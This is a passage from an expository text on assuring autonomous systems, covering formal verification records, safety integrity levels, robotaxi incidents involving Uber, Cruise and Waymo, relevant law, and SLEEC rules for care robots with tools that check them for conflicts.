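An error in one of the five parts does not mean that the rover will crash. As Littlewood and Strigini observe, engineers who discover that a proof is wrong learn nothing from this about the true failure rate, which might be very high or very low. They lose the support the proof gave and have to rely on their other evidence.

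### The record of verified software

Researchers have tested some verified programs to find out where faults remain. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems, which run on several computers and have to keep their data consistent. They found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate.

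CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. Its developers proved that the translation preserves the program's meaning. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported that they had tested it and other C compilers with random programs and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs across all the compilers. The few wrong translations they found in CompCert came from parts outside the proof. For example, the compiler could produce a number too large to fit in a PowerPC processor instruction, a limit that the formal model of the processor had left out. In about six years of computer time, they found no wrong translations in the verified part, although they found errors in the corresponding part of every other compiler they tested.

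In 2009, the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved that its C code behaved as specified. They published a list of their assumptions, which were that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of assembly code were correct. Later work removed the compiler from the list for some processors. Engineers who use seL4 can use the list to see which parts they still have to test.

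In all three cases, proof seems to have worked well for what it covered, although the tests were not exhaustive. But these programs had clearer requirements than most autonomous systems do. C has a written standard, and a distributed database either keeps its data consistent or does not. More of a road vehicle's risk also lies outside the proof, in its cameras and in the behaviour of other people. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said that no such problems yet existed. CompCert and seL4 are good candidates for such assurance, and a simple safety monitor may be another.

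### Two old objections

Some critics have doubted that program proofs give knowledge at all. In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof through a social process of reading it, explaining it to one another and using it in other work. Nobody will do this for thousands of pages of computer output about one program, so they concluded that such output was not a genuine proof.

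Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2019) summarise the replies in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wanted to replace personal trust with formal steps that anyone could check. Peter Naur, another computer scientist, thought a proof convinces people because of how the argument is organised, not because it is formal. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie saw promise in proof assistants, programs that help people build proofs and check each step.

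Proof assistants answer much of the objection, since people no longer have to read every step and can instead examine the checking program, which is often small and shared by many projects. But people still have to read and discuss the specification. Three of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in specifications, so the social process matters most there.

In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection, that a proof is about a mathematical object and so cannot guarantee what a running program, which is a physical process, will do. He was right, and Jackson's relation already allows for this by including W, the assumptions about the world.

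Supporters of formal methods can reply that Fetzer's objection applies equally to the calculations behind a bridge, which people rightly trust, but Littlewood and Strigini show why the comparison is imperfect. Bridge designers can allow for errors in their model by making the bridge stronger than the calculation requires. Software often has no such margin, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs, not under too much load. For example, engineers can add a margin to a braking distance but not to a rule about which vehicle goes first.

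### Putting numbers on an argument

Some methods assign a probability to every claim in an assurance case and calculate one for the whole. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these methods and found little evidence that their results were trustworthy. Most proponents had offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a study of past cases. Graydon and Holloway found examples in which the methods gave implausible answers. They concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to deploy a critical system.

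Averaging or multiplying the confidence in individual claims can give a misleading result. Suppose a case rests on ten essential claims, nine with a confidence of 0.99 and one with 0.1. Averaging gives 0.90, although the case will probably fail. Multiplying avoids this mistake, but 100 claims at 0.99 give only 0.37, so a team that set out its assumptions in detail could score worse than a team that left them hidden.

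Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers who treat other risks quantitatively should do the same for software. Without numbers, people tend to combine test results, proofs and a developer's reputation informally and often unconvincingly. In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo developed a cautious way to combine claims about two channels. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that pA is below 0.0001 and 90 per cent confident that pB is too, the assessor can be 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below the product of the two bounds, one in 100 million. The method adds the doubts of 5 and 10 per cent, so the assessor does not have to assume that they are independent.

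The mathematics is sound, but its inputs are poorly supported. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of pB between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing it. A formula from Littlewood and Strigini shows how little confidence a track record can add. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, an observer with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the probability that the next project fails is still about 8 per cent. Justifying a pB of 0.01 this way would take 98 perfect products, and nobody can observe directly that a product is perfect.

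Numbers are therefore more useful for comparing doubts than for reaching a final verdict. The rover's table shows that the team should work on braking before buying a better model checker, and this holds even if every figure is wrong by a third. An assessor who used the total of 11.6 per cent to approve or reject the rover would be relying on guesses.

### Cost and adoption

The proof of seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years, while designing and writing the software took about two. Around 11 of the 20 were specific to seL4, and the rest went into methods and tools that later projects could reuse. Lighter methods take far less work. The engineers who used RoboChart, for instance, needed only minutes to enter each requirement once they had a model.

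In surveys, Gleirscher and colleagues found that many practitioners consider formal methods promising and want to use them. The obstacles were that the methods are hard to learn, hard to fit into existing ways of working, expensive and difficult to maintain, and can lead engineers to leave something important out of a model. Some experiments suggest that formal methods are very good at finding errors, but researchers dispute how well those experiments were designed.

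Most software works fairly well without proof. Tony Hoare, a pioneer of program proof, asked why in the 1990s. He and MacKenzie credited better programming languages, inspections and testing. Gleirscher and colleagues cite an estimate that inspection, automatic code analysis and testing together can remove up to 99 per cent of defects. For many products that is enough, and the money for a proof would be better spent elsewhere. But in a system with 1,000 defects, at least ten would remain, and any of them might be dangerous.

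Farrell and colleagues reported in 2026 that techniques well known to academics could already solve some problems in assuring autonomous systems, but that engineers did not regularly use them. A small monitor is a sensible place to start, because it takes less work to verify than the main controller.

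## What functional safety leaves out

Engineers who verify a safety monitor must first decide what it should guarantee. In many industries they follow a functional safety standard, such as IEC 61508 or, for cars, ISO 26262. Both start from a list of things that could go wrong and end with requirements, each with a stated level of rigour.

### From a hazard to an integrity level

The list comes from a hazard analysis. One case study in the workshop report by Farrell and colleagues is a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no GPS and may lose its signal. The hazards included flying too close to a surface, hitting the mine's structure and, at worst, causing a fire or explosion. The team therefore wanted the drone to retrace its path and land by itself after a failure. In IEC 61508, a safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there.

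Next, the engineers work out how reliable the function must be. Suppose a warehouse robot without protection would drive into an occupied aisle once every five years, and its owner would accept this once every 10,000 years. A safety function that stops the robot may then fail at most once in 2,000 demands, a probability of 0.0005. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and this figure falls in SIL 3, which runs from 0.0001 to 0.001. Engineers can estimate how often a relay will fail but not how often a programmer's mistake will cause a failure, so for software the level determines which development methods they should use. Formal methods are "highly recommended" at SIL 4, the strictest level.

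Carmakers rate each hazard on three scales. Severity (1 to 3) is how badly it could hurt people, exposure (1 to 4) is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and controllability (1 to 3) is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm. ISO 26262 has a lookup table for combining the ratings, but adding them gives the same answer:

| Sum of the ratings | Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) |
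|---|---|
| 10 | D (strictest) |
| 9 | C |
| 8 | B |
| 7 | A |
| 6 or less | None; ordinary quality management is enough |

For example, a cruise control that accelerates without warning might get 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and only 1 for controllability, because almost any driver can brake. The total is 8, or ASIL B. In a car with no driver, controllability might rise to 3, which would make the same hazard ASIL D. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen call the controllability rating potentially problematic for vehicles without a crew.

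### Harm without a malfunction

Under ISO 26262, safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk combines the probability and severity of physical harm to people. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which means a failure or behaviour that the designers did not intend. According to Koopman and Widen, this in effect assumes that a system is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. In Jackson's terms, the standard deals well with machines that depart from the specification S, but helps much less when S is wrong for the world.

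A 2026 recall of Waymo's robotaxis involved a hazard that the premise does not cover. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how a robotaxi that detected a flooded lane on a faster road might slow down but not stop, even if the water could be too deep to cross. This could happen without anything breaking. In an ordinary car, the driver would decide what to do about the water, so the car's designers never needed a requirement for it.

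ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It deals with weaknesses caused by an incomplete specification or by technology that cannot meet the specification, such as a camera that cannot see through fog. Engineers look for the conditions in which these weaknesses lead to dangerous behaviour, and keep looking until they judge the remaining risk reasonable.

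Koopman and Widen doubt that engineers can always finish this search before release, because there may be many hazards, each very rare. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of hazard and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles. It then meets some hazard every 10,000 miles on average. A million miles of testing would reveal about 100 kinds, and fixing all of them would reduce the rate at which the car meets hazards by only 1 per cent.

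Two other documents extend this coverage. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies the ideas of both ISO standards to learned components in road vehicles, including the choice of training and test data. UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle and counts damage to property, animals and the environment as losses. Its users must consider the vehicle's total risk as well as each hazard, and must track safety indicators after release because some of their assumptions will turn out to be wrong. But UL 4600 leaves the definition of "safe" to whoever writes the safety case.

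### Requirements outside the standards

Even a company that follows all four documents may leave out things that the public expects of a vehicle or its operator:

- Lawful behaviour. The makers of one driving system programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which led to a recall. The software was doing what they intended.
- A fair distribution of risk. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. It also has an unusually high number of emergencies, but Koopman and Widen criticise companies for testing there anyway.
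- Conduct after a crash. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The investigation by NHTSA (2026) covers the car's response after the impact as well as its caution beforehand.
- Honest reporting. Regulators rely on companies to tell them what happened, and Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, left out an essential fact in 2023.
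- Effects on bystanders. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic, as Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, recall. Stopping protected their passengers but not the people stuck behind them.
- Contestability and redress. People affected by a system may want to challenge its behaviour and get a remedy. A school district in Austin, Texas, tried to do this in 2025 without success.

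Safety regulators are aware of these issues. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, from sectors such as nuclear power, rail and aviation. The challenges they list include unfair treatment, accountability, legal liability and giving users a way to contest harmful decisions. The last of these would need broader wording to cover the Austin school district, which was not a user of Waymo's service.

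### A pedestrian outside a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019. According to its summary in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was travelling at about 45 mph. At that speed, it would have covered about 113 metres before hitting her, which was more than enough distance to stop.

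The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path correctly. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes an NTSB document's explanation that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". So the earlier question of whether someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian was a practical one for Uber's engineers.

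With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could reduce the force of a crash but not prevent it, and relied on the human operator to act. She had been looking down at her phone, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If the car was going 40 mph with 1.2 seconds left and had immediately braked at 6 m/s², it would have hit her at about 18 mph. Uber had also switched off the braking system that Volvo had built into the car.

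The NTSB ruled out the car's mechanical condition as a factor. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The software followed its design, so no functional safety requirement was violated in the usual sense. But there were no requirements for handling people who cross the road outside a crosswalk or for braking when a crash is unavoidable. The operator was the safeguard that failed, and Uber had done little to check that she was watching the road.

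### A robotaxi that moved after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her, and stopped. It then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath for about 20 feet. In a recall filing the next month, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and was designed to pull over after that kind of collision.

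Pulling over is normally a protective measure, and the car carried it out as designed. The misclassification was a performance limit of the kind ISO 21448 covers. The missing requirement was simple, and most human drivers would recognise it. After hitting someone, the car must not move until it has located that person. An engineer could write this as a formal property and check the car's decisions against it, but only after someone had thought of the requirement.

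Cruise's conduct afterwards was a separate failure. Its first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended its permits for driverless cars, and in 2024 NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. The company also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000. No requirement on the car could have prevented this, because the duty to report honestly applied to the company.

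### Stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and wait until it has finished loading. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly failed to do so. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars had one function for yielding to school buses and another for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, which include buses. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

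Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. In this case, a requirement had failed. The car was supposed to stay stopped, so its behaviour was arguably a malfunction even under ISO 26262, which includes unintended behaviour as well as broken parts. The underlying mistake was in the priority between two reasonable requirements, the same kind of error that Dennis's team typically finds in agent programs. The property to check is short:

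`G ((stopped ∧ bus_signals) → X (stopped ∨ ¬bus_signals))`

It means that whenever the car is stopped and the bus's signals are on, at the next moment either the car is still stopped or the signals are off. A model checker would cover the case where the car's software classifies the signals as on and the car as blocking the bus, even if the older prediction software rarely produced that combination. It is not public whether Waymo's decision software has a form that such a tool could analyse.

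A later incident shows the limits of that check. On the morning of 12 January 2026, after Waymo had updated its cars, one of them stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The car may have made a correct choice from a false belief, which came from a person. The missing or inadequate requirement was on the remote service, for example that no single answer may overrule what the car's own sensors detect.

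The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. In an email to Waymo, an NHTSA official asked whether the company had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district said Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo replied that it was safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in the district. Waymo's cars had committed about two dozen, but human drivers cover far more miles there, so the totals alone do not show who is safer.

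NHTSA did not treat a favourable comparison as enough. Its investigation includes the system's ability to follow traffic laws about school buses, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). In November 2026 it opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the software update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

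### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen propose definitions that would make comparison with human drivers only one part of judging safety. They define a safety constraint as a limit that stakeholders place on risk or another aspect of the system. A system has acceptable safety if a safety case shows that it meets all its constraints. One constraint will usually require the overall risk to be low enough. Others might forbid breaking traffic laws or shifting risk onto a vulnerable group. They also widen "loss" to include harm to society, such as a delayed ambulance, and count patterns of losses as well as individual ones.

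A variation on one of their examples shows the difference. Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians. With driverless cars, pedestrian deaths double to 40, but deaths among everyone else fall from 80 to 10, so the total falls to 50. The change is a success judged by average risk, but it would fail a constraint that no group's risk may rise. Pedestrians are now twice as likely to die, and most of the benefit goes to people in cars.

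Constraints can also be easier to specify than average risk. Koopman and Widen suggest that a robotaxi should leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the car estimates. Engineers can write this rule in temporal logic and monitor it, much as they can with the SLEEC rules in the next section. Fairness between districts is harder because it is a property of a whole fleet over months, so a monitor in one car could not detect a violation.

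McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, apply the same idea to any complex system. They write each constraint as a contract, which pairs a guarantee with the assumptions it depends on, much like Jackson's W and S. On an autonomous ferry, for example, the motion planner guarantees a safe next position if it receives data on every obstacle, and another component guarantees those data. A city's transport system can have contracts too, so a robotaxi may have to guarantee to stay out of emergency lanes. The two engineers, who work for the assurance company DNV, avoid integrity levels because they think technology now changes too quickly for past experience to justify them. They developed the method after finding that a single assurance case for the whole ferry would be too large to build.

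There are good reasons to keep safety engineering narrower. Injuries can be counted, and a company can test whether its braking system meets an integrity level. "Fair" and "acceptable to stakeholders" have no such test, and a safety engineer has no special authority to decide what they mean. Stakeholders' constraints may also conflict. In the city example, rejecting the cars would prevent 20 pedestrian deaths a year but lead to 70 other deaths. Topcu and colleagues warn that excessive demands for assurance could hold back useful technology and leave society exposed to future shocks.

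Koopman and Widen accept part of this, since they would let ISO 26262 keep its narrower terms. A sensible division of labour would leave the integrity levels to functional safety engineers and give the other constraints their own branches in the assurance case. Lawyers, regulators and the public would decide what those constraints should be. The school bus violations support this division, because Waymo's injury record is good evidence about average risk but does not address the district's complaint. Engineers who take the narrow view also still make a value judgement whenever they choose how hard to assume the car in front can brake.

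### Who answers for the harm

A list of constraints does not settle who is responsible when a system breaks one. In 2020, Simon Burton, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, who included engineers, philosophers and lawyers, described three gaps:

- In the semantic gap, the normal conditions for writing a complete specification are absent. The environment is too varied, the system is too complicated, or designers are handing over decisions that people used to make by judgement.
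- In the responsibility gap, the normal conditions for holding someone morally responsible are absent, because nobody had enough control over the decision or understood it well enough.
- In the liability gap, the normal conditions for compensating victims are absent. For example, an injured person may be unable to prove that anyone was negligent or that the software was defective.

The Tempe crash shows how the first gap can lead to the second. The designers had not specified how the software should handle pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and they left the operator to deal with whatever the software could not. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had neglected her job, but she had not designed the software or switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Koopman and Widen use the term "moral crumple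 zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system in this way. Formal specification can narrow the semantic gap by revealing missing cases, but it cannot determine who should be held responsible when the remaining ones cause harm.

### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to close some of these gaps. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest on the requirements listed above. A vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without human control. The government must set safety principles with the aim of making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and it can commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false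 information. The government has planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, 2 August 2028. The duties apply only indirectly to cars and aircraft, because the EU has to write them into its separate rules for those vehicles.

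UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, allows countries to approve cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's attention, provided the cars follow local traffic rules. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a much broader draft regulation on automated driving. Under the draft, manufacturers would have to produce a safety case, have their safety management system audited, and monitor and report on their vehicles once they are on the road.

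The United States relies more on action after the event. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes and can order a recall for an unreasonable risk to safety. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA also require developers to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, and that it check whether their safeguards were adequate.

Engineers cannot copy these laws directly into a verification tool. The British Act defines travelling "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, which resembles the probabilistic requirements that FRET can now express. But someone still has to choose the risk threshold and decide whether crossing a solid white line to pass a badly parked van should count as an infraction.

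## Writing social, legal and ethical norms as checkable rules

Engineers can check a social or ethical requirement much as they check any other, once someone has written it as a precise rule about what a system senses and does. Researchers at the University of York and elsewhere have developed a language for writing such rules. They call them SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms that the rules express. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a process with five stages:

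1. List the system's capabilities, meaning what it can sense and do.
2. Work with users, lawyers, ethicists and others to turn general principles into rules about those capabilities.
3. Check the rules for conflicts and other faults.
4. Build the rules into the system, both in its training data and as guardrails that limit its actions during operation.
5. Verify that the system obeys the rules.

If a problem arises at one stage, the team may have to return to an earlier one. If the team cannot complete a stage, it abandons the project. Calinescu and colleagues consider this a good outcome because it prevents the use of a system that would violate people's norms.

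### From a principle to a rule

Their example is a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It helps with cooking pasta and calls emergency support if there is a fire or if it detects the user lying on the floor. The researchers chose these tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

One relevant principle is autonomy, the idea that people should make their own decisions about their lives. A robot has no sensor for autonomy, so the team needs a proxy, as engineers do when they specify perception. Here the proxy is assent, so the robot should call for help after a fall only if the user agrees. The team then links assent to the robot's ability to recognise speech, which lets it ask the user and record the answer as humanAssents.

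The basic form of a rule is "when" a trigger occurs, "then" the robot must respond, often within a time limit. An "unless" clause adds a defeater, which in a SLEEC rule is a condition that suspends or changes the required response. These are three of the robot's rules:

| Rule | Trigger | Required response | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | If userOccupied, RemindLater instead |
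| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | If not humanAssents, no CallEmergencySupport for 4 minutes |

Names that start with a capital letter are events. The others are measures, pieces of information the robot can look up when it needs them. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, 2025) developed the language with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, and require every prohibition to have a time limit, because otherwise a single event could disable an action permanently.

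### A fall and a smoke alarm

R2 and R3 both look reasonable, but sometimes the robot cannot obey both. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help. R3 then forbids a call until minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute s, R2 requires a call between minutes s and s + 2. The rules clash if the ban covers that whole period:

`s + 2 ≤ 4, so s ≤ 2`

The robot therefore has no acceptable option if the alarm sounds at most two minutes after the fall. With an alarm at minute 1, for example, it has to call by minute 3 but must not call before minute 4. With an alarm at minute 3, it can wait until the ban ends and still call by minute 5. (These figures follow from the rule as Calinescu and colleagues print it, although their discussion mentions a ban of three minutes.)

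They suggest cutting the ban to one minute. Under R2, the robot always has two minutes to call, so a one-minute ban that starts before the alarm cannot cover the whole period.

This works only if the alarm comes after the fall and the robot reports the fall once. Suppose the alarm sounds first, and the user falls 90 seconds later and refuses help. If the robot has not yet called about the fire, it has 30 seconds left to do so, and the new ban covers all 30. A robot that called as soon as the alarm sounded would avoid the conflict, but R2 doesn't require it to. If the robot's software repeated HumanOnFloor every minute while the user lay there, each report would start a new ban, and the robot could never call.

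Even when there is no fire, the shorter ban means that a refusal protects the user for only one minute instead of four. The team could instead keep the four minutes and add an exception for fires, which would remove the conflict whichever event came first. Calinescu and colleagues suggest something similar for the robot's guardrails, with a smoke alarm taking priority over the ban. A checker can show that two rules conflict, but people have to decide which repair does least harm to the values behind them.

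### A user who cannot answer

R3's second fault is that it delays help for an unconscious user, who cannot make the choice the rule was meant to respect. Because the user cannot assent, R3 forbids the robot to call for four minutes. After that the robot may call, but no rule requires it to.

The repair is to limit the ban to users who respond to the robot but do not assent:

| User's condition | Original R3 | Revised R3 |
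|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Responds but does not agree | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Does not respond | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

The revised rule uses a new measure, userResponsive, so the robot needs a new ability to supply it. It could ask "Are you okay?" and use a neural network to detect a response. The team must go back to the first stage to add this ability, and the rule now depends on another learned component.

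A later stage can also undo the repair. Calinescu and colleagues say the guardrail for the revised rule blocks the call unless the user assents or a higher-priority condition, such as a fire, applies. A programmer who followed this description literally would again leave the unconscious user without help.

### Checking pairs of rules and whole sets

Getir Yaman and colleagues translate social, legal and ethical rules into tock-CSP, a mathematical notation for sequences of events in which a special event, "tock", marks each unit of time. The model checker FDR then checks each pair of rules for conflicts, where no robot could always obey both, and for redundancy, where obeying one guarantees obeying the other. They applied the method to a firefighting drone and a robot that helps people dress.

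Some faults involve more than two rules. Suppose a robot must signal as soon as the user asks it to open the curtains, and must open them within 20 minutes of signalling. A third rule, requiring it to open them within 30 minutes of the request, is redundant, but this is clear only when the other two rules are considered together.

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, therefore check the whole set at once. Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the rules into logic and checks them with a solver. To check whether a rule can ever apply without causing a violation, the solver searches for a run that includes the rule's trigger and obeys every rule. If none exists, the solver produces a proof, which the tool uses to highlight the conflicting words in the original rules. The tool also searches for situations that the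 robot can reach without breaking a rule but where it must then break one, such as the smoke alarm 90 seconds before a fall.

LEGOS-SLEEC can also check the rules against what the robot should be able to do and what it should never do. Suppose a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. These rules do not conflict, but together they require the robot to leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If the care home wants it to stay for at least 30 minutes, the rules are too restrictive. The rules are insufficient if the robot can obey all of them and still do something it should never do.

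Feng and colleagues tested the tool on 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots, a tree-disease drone and an autonomous car. They found 62 issues, about one for every four rules. The eight people who wrote the rules included a lawyer, an ethicist, a philosopher and a psychologist, which suggests that such faults are common even when specialists write the rules. None of the eight had developed the tool, but all of them co-wrote the paper, so the study provides little evidence about how a care provider's own staff would manage. According to *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a later version of the tool has a better interface and clearer explanations of faults, but its developers tried it with only four people, from different disciplines.

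Feng and colleagues say that their check for particular situations can miss conflicts in which no response is blocked at the moment its rule applies.

### A design that calls too late

Once the rules are consistent, the team has to show that the robot obeys them. Engineers can draw the robot's software in RoboChart, translate the diagram into tock-CSP and have FDR compare it with each rule. In the example from Calinescu and colleagues, the engineers had mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before it dealt with an emergency. FDR found this counterexample, in which each tock is one minute:

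1. It is mealtime and the user is not busy, so the robot tells the user.
2. A minute later, the robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls.
3. The robot carries on for three minutes before it abandons the task.
4. Another two minutes pass. The user assents, and the robot calls for help.

The call comes five minutes after the fall, but R3 allows only four.

The comparison needed a new definition of when a design obeys a rule. The usual definition requires any event in the rule to appear in the design as well. But a robot can obey a rule that applies above a certain temperature without having its own thermometer, because it could get the temperature from another device. Getir Yaman and colleagues therefore treat measures differently from events, so that a rule restricts what the robot does but not how it gets its information. As with the rover's broken camera, the proof gives no protection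 if the robot fails to notice the fall.

### What "unless" means

A rule's meaning also depends on how its exceptions interact. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) translates rules into classical logic so that a robot can use standard software to work out its obligations. In one example, a user in a nursing home asks a robot to open the curtains. The robot should do so unless the user is undressed, in which case it should leave the curtains closed and explain why. But if the undressed user is highly distressed, it should open them anyway.

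The word "unless" can suggest more than it means. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to imply that she will miss the meeting if she is in Rome, but she might attend remotely. Troquard and colleagues therefore take the sentence to mean only that Ana attends if she is not in Rome. What happens otherwise must come from a separate part of the rule. The curtain rule becomes:

`(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)`

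Here a means that the user asks the robot to open the curtains, d that the user is dressed and h that the user is highly distressed. The robot's possible obligations are to open the curtains (o), not to open them (n) and to explain why it will not (s). If the user asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, the robot must not open the curtains (n) and must explain why (s).

Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules implies an obligation is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This matters little for the small sets of rules that people have written so far. A bigger limitation is that the translation cannot represent time, so it could not reveal the clash between the fall and the smoke alarm. It also treats o and n as separate statements. If one rule required the robot to open the curtains and another required it to keep them closed, the solver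 would find no contradiction unless someone added that o and n exclude each other.

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret rules with several exceptions. Troquard and colleagues treat each exception as an exception to the one before it, so the second applies only if the first is true. In Calinescu and colleagues' process, the last true exception takes priority, even if the earlier ones are false.

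The difference could affect a patient's safety. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote rules for a robot that helps people with diabetes during rehabilitation. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise, with three exceptions:

1. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
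2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

Suppose a patient completes every repetition but hurts a knee. The first exception is false, so on Troquard and colleagues' reading the robot ignores the other two and shows the next exercise. On the other reading, it alerts a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues use the first reading and chose the order to avoid unnecessary interruptions. They say the robot's ordinary program should deal with severe physical problems. But a physiotherapist who read the rule in English could easily assume that it protected this patient.

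### Enforcing the rules during operation

De Sanctis and colleagues also built software to enforce such rules while a robot works. A monitor turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the patient is not exercising". A second component works out which obligations follow from the rules, and a third turns those obligations into tasks that override the robot's planned ones. The rules are separate from the robot's main program, so a care team could change them without rebuilding the robot.

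The researchers ran 750 tests with random combinations of conditions. The software chose the expected obligation in every test, taking 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. With much larger artificial sets of rules, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it was still less than 300 milliseconds for sets of about 300 clauses. The rehabilitation robot has only nine rules, with 23 clauses in total, so speed is unlikely to be a problem.

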